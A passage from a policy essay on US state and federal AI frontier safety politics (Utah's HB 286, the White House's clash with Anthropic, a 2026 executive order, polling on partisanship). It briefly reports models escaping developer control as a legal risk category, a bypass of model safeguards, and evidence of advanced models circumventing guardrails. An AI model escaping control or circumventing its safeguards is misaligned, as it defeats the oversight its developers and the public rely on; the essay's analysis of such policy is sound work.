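The votes in Sacramento differed slightly from the companies' reactions. SB 1047 passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May 2024, with CalCompute already in the text, but nine senators voted against the final version in August. Opposition to SB 53 also grew after an early vote. One Senate committee approved it 13 to 0, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Republicans Brian Jones, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Suzette Valladares among the yes votes. At that stage the bill consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and CalCompute. After the Assembly added the duty to publish safety frameworks, eight senators voted no.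 Republicans held only ten seats in the chamber, and if most of the eight votes were theirs, as seems likely, they objected more to the frontier duties than to CalCompute, a computing cluster with "equitable" in its description.

New York's RAISE Act, which Democrats also sponsored, was similarly narrowed within a single year. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final version that was less strict than the original bill and closer to SB 53. Two Republican members of Congress objected that New York would become a national regulator, an objection unrelated to equity. Sacks even praised Hochul, a Democrat, for bringing her state's bill into line with California's. He was praising the uniformity, not the law itself, but he was apparently willing to judge a Democratic bill by its contents.

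### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. Another Republican, Mike McKell, sponsored it in the state Senate. The bill largely copied SB 53 and applied to developers that had used at least 10^26 operations to train a model, the same threshold as Biden's order. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more had the heaviest duties.

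These companies would have had to publish and follow a safety plan explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, act on the results, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased models from theft. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model has to contribute to the harm by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

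The bill also required a child protection plan from any company whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. Developers had to report a safety incident to the state's AI policy office within 15 days, or to law enforcement or another public safety agency within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. They also had to report every three months on risks from models they used internally. Employees who suffered retaliation for raising concerns could sue for double their lost pay. Fines went up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the bill would not have let Utah stop a company from releasing a model.

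A committee voted 8 to 0 for the bill on January 27 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 5 the House "circled" the bill, or put it on hold (FastDemocracy, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026). House leaders had cancelled a floor vote because of unresolved questions (Deseret News, 2026). The White House memo calling the bill "unfixable" is dated February 12, a week after the House put the bill on hold.

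The legislative record shows that the hold came before the memo, so the memo could not have caused it, though UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reverses that order. White House pressure may still have played a part. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on February 15, reported that officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. They offered no changes that would make it acceptable, and a source said that one official told Fiefia he could do nothing to satisfy them.

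The bill made no further progress. On March 6 the House struck its enacting clause and filed it with the bills that had not passed, according to PRIA (2026), a service that tracks legislation. The timeline kept by the advocacy group Better Utah shows that the bill never left the House, contrary to some later reports that it died in the state Senate.

The White House's memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is a single sentence that gives no grounds beyond the administration's "AI Agenda". It is unclear whether the White House objected to the duties, to state action of any kind or to the people behind the bill. Utah's leaders were more specific. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore told the Deseret News that a state should regulate products that reach consumers and leave the underlying technology alone. Senate President Stuart Adams and McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, worried that a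 patchwork of state rules could threaten national security during an AI race. Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand federal concerns about a state writing rules that touched on national security. Before the memo, Fiefia had tried to head off this kind of objection by telling the committee that the bill didn't touch development and only asked companies to explain how they would keep people safe and to report incidents.

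Groups outside the legislature had other objections. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank in Utah, said the bill went beyond the laws in California and New York and would be very hard to comply with. Conservative Ladies of America worried in *Why the White House Wants Utah's AI Transparency Bill Dead* that companies would have to check users' ages, which could lead to digital identity systems and weaken parents' rights. That worry comes from the child protection half of the bill.

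None of these objections mentions equity, and most would apply to any state's frontier law. Schultz also promised to go ahead with a separate bill by Fiefia on companion chatbots, which had cleared the House by late February, according to Cabrera. Republican leaders were willing to regulate chatbots for children, so their hesitation over HB 286 was probably about its frontier duties.

Utah's HB 286 is the hardest case for people who blame bundling. It had a Republican sponsor, no equity content and a popular conservative cause, yet a Republican White House opposed it outright. California's SB 53 imposed similar duties, and Sacks had criticised it for adding to a patchwork of state rules. The White House seems to have disliked both, but it had far more influence over Republican legislators in Utah than over Democrats in California.

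Some conservatives concluded that the administration had been insincere about "woke" regulation. The magazine Compact called Sacks's argument about Colorado a "canard", because the administration had made Utah its first major target after the December 2025 order. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) made a similar complaint and added that Sacks had promised not to use the order against child safety rules. The criticism is partly fair, but the Justice Department went to court against Colorado in April. The administration could have sincerely objected to "woke" state laws and also opposed others.

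Many other Republicans disagreed with the White House. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that state-led efforts were "fully consistent with conservative principles", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Fiefia ran for the state Senate that year and beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Many factors affect primaries, but sponsoring a frontier safety bill that Trump's staff had condemned clearly didn't stop him from winning. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

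In September 2026 Cox, Utah's Republican governor, asked Congress to impose duties much like those in HB 286, including mandatory incident reports and protection for employees who raise concerns. He wanted them to be a national minimum that states could exceed, according to FOX 13's *Gov. Cox calls on AI framework*. The same day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in Rascon's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*.

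### Did the clean bills come too late?

People who blame bundling have a serious reply. All four bills came after Biden's order of October 2023, and three of them also came after the Gemini episode. They can argue that by then Republicans in Washington already associated the AI safety movement and its vocabulary with progressive politics, and that leaving equity out of a new bill couldn't undo the association.

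The best evidence for the reply is how some conservative outlets attacked HB 286. Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* examines Encode and the Secure AI Project, two groups that promoted the bill and had also sponsored SB 53. It traces Encode's money to liberal foundations, notes that several of its employees list pronouns on LinkedIn, and reports that its website no longer carries posts criticising immigration enforcement and discussing racism in algorithms. Encode had given Fiefia's campaign $10,000 days before he introduced the bill. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* is cruder and describes the bill as the work of "leftist" operatives behind a Republican mask. A Republican who read either article might well have decided that HB 286 was really a Democratic bill.

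But these attacks are mostly about donors and staff. The Secure AI Project's chief executive used to work for the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives heavily to Democrats and is a major funder of AI safety. Critics could make that connection even if no AI policy had ever included an equity provision. The only part of the case that concerns equity in AI is the posts about racism in algorithms. Both articles appeared after the White House had opposed the bill, so they can't have prompted its memo. Conservative opinion also varied, even within one publication. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended HB 286 as a measured bill.

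It's also hard to say when the association became fixed. After the veto of SB 1047 in the autumn of 2024, Ball warned that AI safety "could easily transition" into "just another generic left-wing cause" if its supporters allied with unions and campaigners against misinformation. Within weeks he wrote that the Biden administration's approach had already turned many Republicans against AI safety. Both statements could be true if Republicans had misjudged a movement that was still politically mixed. But a year later the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) described the split in AI policy as one between people who want faster development and people who want more caution, which isn't the same as a split between left and right. The essay also presented SB 53 as mostly harmless and in many ways good, although the same organisation had earlier published one of the most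 hostile accounts of equity in AI regulation.

The unanimous committee vote in Utah and the letter from 50 Republican lawmakers also count against a broad version of the reply. If Republicans generally had firmly associated AI safety rules with equity, Republican legislators would have been wary of HB 286 from the start. The reply is more plausible if it is limited to officials in Washington and the tech right, meaning the investors, founders and officials in Trump's coalition who favour fast development and light regulation.

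The reply can also make the claim almost impossible to disprove, because its defenders can blame the defeat of any bill without equity content on earlier bundling. Testing the claim requires cases where it predicts something different from a plain dislike of regulation. Opponents who dislike regulation should resist less as a bill's duties get lighter, while opponents who distrust the movement should respond more to who supports the bill and what those supporters call it. The difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 fits a dislike of regulation, but it mostly concerns how AI companies behaved, and nobody says that companies opposed SB 1047 because of an association with equity.

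A fairer test would be for legislators in two Republican states to introduce the same text, one with support from Encode and the Secure AI Project, the other with support only from family groups and national security conservatives. If the White House fought both equally hard, the "too late" reply would be much weaker. Records of the conversations with Fiefia could also help, particularly if officials had complained about his allies. The opponents' histories would be useful too. Biden's order probably doesn't explain why someone who already opposed duties on technology companies in 2020 still opposes them. An official who once favoured testing rules and turned against them after the order would be a good example of what the reply describes.

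The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025, fits neither explanation well. This federal law targets sexual images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. It requires online platforms to remove such images, so his administration doesn't reject every new rule for technology companies. Encode had campaigned for the act and says it was present when Trump signed it.

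## Frontier safety under the second Trump administration

By October 2025 federal AI policy had little equity content left. Trump had revoked Biden's order, limited which chatbots agencies could buy, and told NIST to delete references to diversity from its risk framework. White House advisers still stepped up their attacks on frontier safety, mainly targeting Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had supported state safety laws. This suggests that equity was not the main objection to frontier safety.

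### Sacks's case against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture here means frightening governments into writing rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", and neither charge concerned bias or fairness.

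About a week later, Sacks made his remark about an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states. He was replying to Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, who had called Anthropic "one of the good guys". 404 Media took Sacks to be referring to Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year moratorium on state AI rules and its support for California's SB 53. The only equity language in SB 53 describes a public computing cluster.

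Sacks conflated frontier safety laws with equity laws in a short post during a quarrel, but he distinguished them when he spoke at greater length. On the *All-In* podcast, around the time SB 53 became law, he said the bill wasn't bad by itself but that there would be trouble if fifty states each wanted their own reports, according to MeriTalk. His "woke AI" complaint was about Colorado's discrimination law, which he thought would force developers to "build in a new DEI layer".

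Sacks also explained on the podcast why the Colorado argument was useful. He said Republicans had refused to back the moratorium because they didn't want to look like supporters of "Big Tech". He expected more of them to "come on board" once they realised that Democratic states' rules were bad for conservatives. He may well have believed what he said about Colorado, but he was also using it to win Republican support for a policy he wanted in order to help start-ups and compete with China.

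Much of the hostility was about party loyalty. Sacks said that Anthropic had portrayed itself "as a foe of the Trump administration" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He had some grounds for saying so. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and wanted stricter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic had also hired two of Biden's AI staff, Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, and a Biden adviser, Ben Buchanan. Semafor had reported that these appointments and the company's lobbying against the moratorium angered people around Trump, according to *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a post on LessWrong. Sacks was still bringing up the Biden staff in March 2026, in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump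 AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026).

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, came closer to the bundling claim. He wrote that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and were angry at losing influence. He also accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in" laws for the whole country. This is good evidence that a senior official saw the safety movement as partisan. But Krishnan was complaining about whom the movement worked with, and Nolan mentions no equity provision when describing his post.

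Anthropic tried to answer the "woke" charge. In a statement on October 21, Amodei praised Trump's Action Plan, quoted Vance with approval and cited studies that had found Claude no more politically biased than other models. The next month the company publicised its work on political neutrality, though it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024 (Fortune, 2025). This doesn't seem to have helped much. In August 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026). This repeated his original complaint about regulation, which political balance in Claude's answers could not have addressed.

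### A safe target

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, tried to explain why Sacks attacked safety advocates at all. Leicht thought they were perhaps the most pro-technology and least left-wing of the tech right's opponents, and that populists who wanted to protect jobs from automation should have bothered Sacks more.

Leicht's answer is that the tech right brings Trump experts, money and business connections, but hardly any voters. It therefore tends to win on subjects that most voters ignore, and has to be careful about fighting Republican factions with voters behind them. If Sacks had been as dismissive about job losses or mental health as he was about frontier risks, powerful Republicans in Congress would have started to question why he was in the White House. Attacking safety advocates carried no such danger, because "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety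 senators".

Leicht infers a motive from incentives, with no testimony from Sacks or his staff, and he presents this as one neglected factor among several. The others include a feud within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's own "hasty political alignments". He also slightly overstates the movement's isolation. Josh Hawley and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, had already proposed a bill that pleased safety advocates, although Leicht thought such bills were mostly self-promotion.

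Still, the explanation, unlike bundling, accounts for why Sacks picked some fights and avoided others. According to Leicht, the tech right backed away from the moratorium in July 2025 when it became a prominent fight that its side looked likely to lose. A few months later, Sacks attacked a company and a movement that few Republicans would defend.

The safety movement may have lacked Republican allies partly because Biden had tied its cause to equity, as people who blame bundling can argue. But AE Studio's survey suggests that the movement had recruited very few conservatives to begin with, and leaving equity out of Biden's order would not have changed that.

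### The Pentagon and the "woke company"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon did not at first see these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

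That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the military. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

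In the middle of the talks, on January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treated equity and suppliers' limits as one problem. In a single paragraph, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he said that diversity, equity and inclusion "have no place" in the department and demanded models without usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications. The paragraph's heading describes clarifying "Responsible AI" by replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Here it was an opponent of the limits on weapons and surveillance who grouped them with DEI, although Anthropic had justified them by what the law covers and what Claude could reliably do.

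On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Biden had based his frontier reporting rule on the same law, and some Republicans in Congress had objected. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

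Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump wrote that the country would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, accusing it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and mocking its "defective altruism". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

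Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, temporarily blocked the measures (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). On August 27 she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Michigan Public expected the government to fight the ruling, and a narrower case about a second designation was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington.

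Neither Trump, in his post, nor the government's lawyers cited a rule about race, sex or any other protected group that "woke" could refer to. In the Pentagon's formal justification, a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained about Anthropic's terms of service, its alleged wish to approve military operations, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Claude "could contain hidden biases", but as a means of sabotage. The government's lawyers later spoke of undisclosed guardrails expressing the company's "private view of morality", in Lawfare's words.

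Trump seems to have used "woke" for a company that defied him and that he considered left-wing. Bundling may have helped the word stick, since Sacks had been applying it to Anthropic for months. But Michael was still exchanging contract language with Amodei on March 4, when he wrote "I think we are very close here". He is unlikely to have done that if the company's supposed politics had been the real obstacle. The episode is also only indirect evidence about frontier safety rules. Anthropic was a supplier limiting what its customer could do, and many officials who favour testing AI models would object to that.

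### Mythos and the turn towards oversight

On April 7, less than six weeks after Trump's post, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in computer code. People can use such a model to repair software or to break into it, so the company first offered it for defensive work. By April 17, while the government was still defending its "woke company" ban in court, Amodei was discussing cooperation on Mythos with senior White House officials. News reports that Lin cites say the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using it around the same time.

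The White House then began drafting an executive order on advanced models. According to The Week's *AI*, The New York Times reported that officials were considering "a formal government review process" for new models before release. Tina Nguyen of The Verge wrote that the change came because Mythos had frightened national security officials, other countries were writing their own rules, and Sacks had been pushed out of his job in March.

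Industry got much of what it wanted in the executive order on frontier AI that Trump signed on June 2. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says a May draft gave the government up to 90 days' access to a model before the developer could share it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump postponed the draft, and the signed order allows 30 days. The order also rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*.

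Under the order, the NSA decides when a model's hacking abilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then submit it for review before release, which gives them and the government time to repair any flaws. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. CAISI had in fact already tested unreleased models by agreement, but Trump had not previously put his name to such a scheme.

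| | Biden's reporting duty (2023) | Trump's June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Would companies have to take part? | Yes, once Commerce finished its rule | No |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and test results | Up to 30 days' early access to the model |
| Which models | Those above a computing threshold, until Commerce set its own | Those the NSA judges to have advanced cyber capabilities |
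| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations and self-replication | Cyberattacks |

Officials could learn more about a particular model under Trump's order than under Biden's, because they can examine it themselves, but developers can decline to take part. Before the signing, Mike Masnick of TechDirt called Trump's plan more "stringent and compliance-oriented" than Biden's, but that description doesn't suit a voluntary order.

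A presidential memorandum on June 6 then replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, which Trump had not revoked in his first week. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires rigorous testing of the AI that security agencies adopt and prioritizes research on keeping AI controllable. It also bars any company from being able to disable a system the military depends on, which reads like a response to the Anthropic dispute. Another clause forbids the agencies' AI to "embed ideological bias", so Trump, like Biden, put safety and a cultural aim in the same document.

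Six days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The department's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a bypass method, presumably a way round the models' safeguards. The administration had just promised not to require licences, yet its order in effect took two models off the market. It's hard to say how much the order reflected alarm about the models and how much it reflected distrust of Anthropic.

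In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), written for the Arms Control Association, Michael Klare attributes the June directives to the Pentagon dispute, to Mythos and to evidence of advanced models circumventing their guardrails. He adds that similar hacking abilities would soon be available from other companies, some of them Chinese. House Republicans explained the order in much the same way. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that models can find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks with little human help.

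The White House changed its mind because of a model from the company it had attacked most, during a lawsuit over that attack. If framing had mattered most, it should have waited for evidence from a source it liked better. Equity can't explain the timing either, because federal frontier policy had no equity provisions left to remove that spring. A visible danger explains it better, although Sacks's departure in March may have made officials readier to act.

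Framing probably still affected the order's form. Its text refers to innovation, security and cyberattacks, gives the NSA a leading role, and covers the danger that intelligence officials already knew how to measure. Someone who thinks "AI safety" had become an unusable phrase could reasonably argue that officials accepted oversight once they could call it something else.

### September

Visible danger was not always persuasive. By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were themselves calling for slower development. Speaking in Ireland on September 13, Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Around the same time, he said that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president.

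Sacks said that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed and rejected an emergency moratorium on development, though he wanted a summit with Trump and the heads of the main AI companies. Basu reports that Trump's allies in venture capital saw the warnings as a ploy by dominant companies to lock in favourable regulation. Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic eleven months earlier, and it does not depend on any objection to "woke AI".

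Trump faced different demands in the two episodes. After Mythos, officials could respond by examining models and using them for defence. In September, the companies wanted to slow a race that he thought the country had to win.

Attacking safety advocates had become politically riskier, however. Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Rogers was running in a swing state and evidently didn't expect agreeing with the head of a "woke company" to lose him the election. Basu still thought federal regulation unlikely before early 2029, whichever party won Congress, because any bill would have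 to survive Trump's veto.

On September 29 Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that he called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. That spring Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser whom Anthropic had hired, had proposed mandatory audits under government supervision. The accord includes outside auditors but does not make audits mandatory. Seven months before signing it, Trump had promised never to do business with Anthropic again.

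## What surveys and experiments show about framing and party

Equity provisions could only have hurt frontier safety politically if voters or politicians reacted to them. Polls measure what voters think about AI, and experiments can measure whether mentioning equity changes their minds. But much of the fight has been among officials, lobbyists and donors, whom pollsters rarely interview.

### What Republicans and Democrats want

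Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults a year later, 52 percent of all respondents were more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021.

People can be worried without wanting new rules. On rules, the size of the gap between the parties depends heavily on the question.

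| View | Pollster, date and sample | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 83% | 88% |
| The government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025, national sample of adults | 79% | 88% |
| Models should go through a "formal review process" | AI Policy Institute, same poll | 64% | 76% |
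| The government has done too little about AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | 53% | 77% |

Gallup's question is the most useful of these because it includes a trade-off. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition. Only 9 percent of adults preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. However, the question combined AI safety with data security, so someone who cared only about privacy would have given the same answer as someone worried about biological weapons.

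The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group, so its figures need more caution. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute reports that 82 percent of likely voters think companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it. The institute asked people to agree or disagree with statements, a format that tends to inflate agreement, and few people would say they opposed an off switch. The question about formal review, reported by the Miami Herald, describes something a government might actually do, and Republican support was 19 points lower.

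ARI, another advocacy group, asked people to choose among policies. According to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), 71 percent of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17 percent voluntary testing by companies, and 12 percent no testing before release. A choice among policies is better evidence than agreement with a single statement, though ARI still chose the questions and decided to publish the answers.

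Fox News polls show a similar preference for caution, and the network has no obvious reason to exaggerate support for regulation. In December 2025, Balara (2025) reported that eight in ten registered voters favoured developing AI carefully, while two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed. The parties differed more clearly on working with other countries. A May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation internationally, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Frontier safety proposals that depend on a treaty may therefore meet Republican resistance unrelated to equity.

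The widest gap in the table, 24 points, is in the Annenberg survey, whose party figures come from ScienceBlog. Respondents judged the government's record while Trump was president, and Democrats probably found it easier than Republicans to criticise him. Even so, just over half of Republicans said their own party's administration had done too little.

### Has the party gap widened since 2023?

The gap between the parties in general concern about AI has closed. In 2023, Republicans were more worried than Democrats, 46 percent of whom said they were more concerned than excited, according to Mahoning Matters. So when Biden issued his order, Republican voters were, if anything, readier than Democrats to hear that AI was dangerous.

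The parties have swapped places on trust in the government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that in March 2025, two months after Trump's return, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. The heading of a February 2026 Pew Research Center chart, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, describes the same reversal. Voters' trust in both parties apparently depended on who would be doing the regulating. Jon Schweppe similarly distrusted the officials behind Biden's order.

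In 2024 Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally favourably, according to The Washington Times (2026), which cites the Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations. Since then Republicans have become more positive and Democrats much more negative. This could eventually weaken Republican support for putting duties on those companies.

It is harder to say whether the gap over frontier safety rules has widened. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask both parties' voters the same question about testing or reporting in 2023 and again in 2026. The questions in the table differ too much from one another to show such a change.

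Most voters don't seem to think of AI as either party's issue. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, a 2026 poll from a progressive organisation, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25 percent trusted Republicans more. Most of the rest trusted neither or didn't know. Sixty percent of the sample wanted more AI regulation. If tying AI governance to equity had convinced the public that regulation was a Democratic project, Democrats would probably have a clearer lead among those people.

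### No direct experiment on AI

The polls can't show how equity provisions affect support for AI safety rules, because the pollsters didn't vary whether a rule included them. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to see either a frontier safety rule alone or the same rule with an equity provision attached. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), is about campaigning. Researchers told some people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, then asked about AI policy. The experiment varied which party misused AI, but the bundling claim is about which party proposes the rules, so the results can't settle that claim.

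In the experiment, about 41 percent of the 1,477 participants who rated the Republican Party far above the Democratic Party favoured an immediate, temporary ban on building or using powerful AI systems. That is more drastic than anything in Biden's order. Some of these participants had just read about AI being used to deceive voters, which may have raised the figure.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. If about 75 percent of Republicans support a testing rule on its own, a researcher would need roughly 1,200 Republicans for each version of the rule to have a good chance of detecting a five-point drop. Most of the polls above interviewed fewer Republicans than that in total. The researcher could also vary the sponsor's party to separate the effect of equity from the effect of a Democratic president's name.

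### Changing the message

Researchers have run closer tests in other policy fields. In 2021 Micah English and Joshua Kalla, political scientists at Yale, tested whether arguments about racial equality help or hurt policies that aren't specifically about race. They used six policies, according to Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism*: a $15 minimum wage, student debt forgiveness, looser housing rules, the Green New Deal, Medicare for All and marijuana reform. As one example of racial framing by Democrats, they cited a Biden White House fact sheet that said spending on roads and railways would "advance racial equity". The later fact sheet on Biden's AI order used similar framing.

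English and Kalla asked 5,089 people to rate their support for each policy on a seven-point scale. The policy stayed the same, but its description was neutral or stressed class, race, or both. The class argument raised support by 0.09 points, according to AlterNet's *The media grossly distorted a new study about Democrats and race* (2021). The share of people who expressed any support rose by 2.1 percentage points, according to a passage quoted by Jabberwocking. Neither the race argument nor the combined argument had a detectable effect on the sample as a whole.

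Combining race and class raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans. AlterNet, a left-wing site, plays down the Republican result because its concern is how Democrats can win elections. But the drop in Republican support is the more important result for frontier safety, which needs some Republican votes in Congress.

Another experiment found that a similar message could help. Brock-Petroshius and Gilens (2025), in *Race- and Class-Based Messaging and Anti-Carceral Policy Support*, tested longer arguments for relying less on prisons and police, using 2,320 voters in Los Angeles County. The argument combining race and class raised support by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, mostly among Black and Latino voters, while White voters' support hardly changed. The researchers found no evidence that the effect varied by party, but a sample from a heavily Democratic county is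 weak evidence about Republicans nationally.

Brock-Petroshius and Gilens suggest that the difference may depend on the issue. Voters already connect criminal justice with race, so a racial argument seems relevant. By contrast, in English and Kalla's experiment, a racial argument reduced support for affordable housing and Medicare for All. The issue may matter in the same way within AI policy. An argument about racial equality fits a law on hiring software, because the law is meant to prevent discrimination, but it would seem out of place beside a rule on whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. If so, a joint message would hurt support for frontier safety rules more than support for anti-discrimination law, though nobody has tested this.

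### Changing the package

Biden's order contained equity provisions as well as equity language, so experiments that change what a policy contains are closer to the bundling claim.

The best-known of these seems to contradict it. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, surveyed 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019. They showed each person three pairs of climate packages and asked which one in each pair they preferred. The packages varied at random in six features: a social programme, an economic programme, a carbon tax, the cost to households, government spending and the party of the sponsors. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a package's chance of being chosen.

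Adding affordable housing raised that chance by 11 percentage points, a $15 minimum wage by 9 and a job guarantee by 12. Republicans were indifferent to the housing and minimum wage measures, but government-run health insurance and free college made them less likely to choose a package. Cost mattered more than any of these measures, as raising a household's monthly energy bill by $55 instead of $10 cut support by 21 points.

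People who disliked both packages still had to choose one, so the result doesn't mean that 11 percent more Americans would support a climate law if it included housing. The additions were also mainly economic benefits that many voters would expect to share in, and none was an equity provision of the kind at issue in AI policy.

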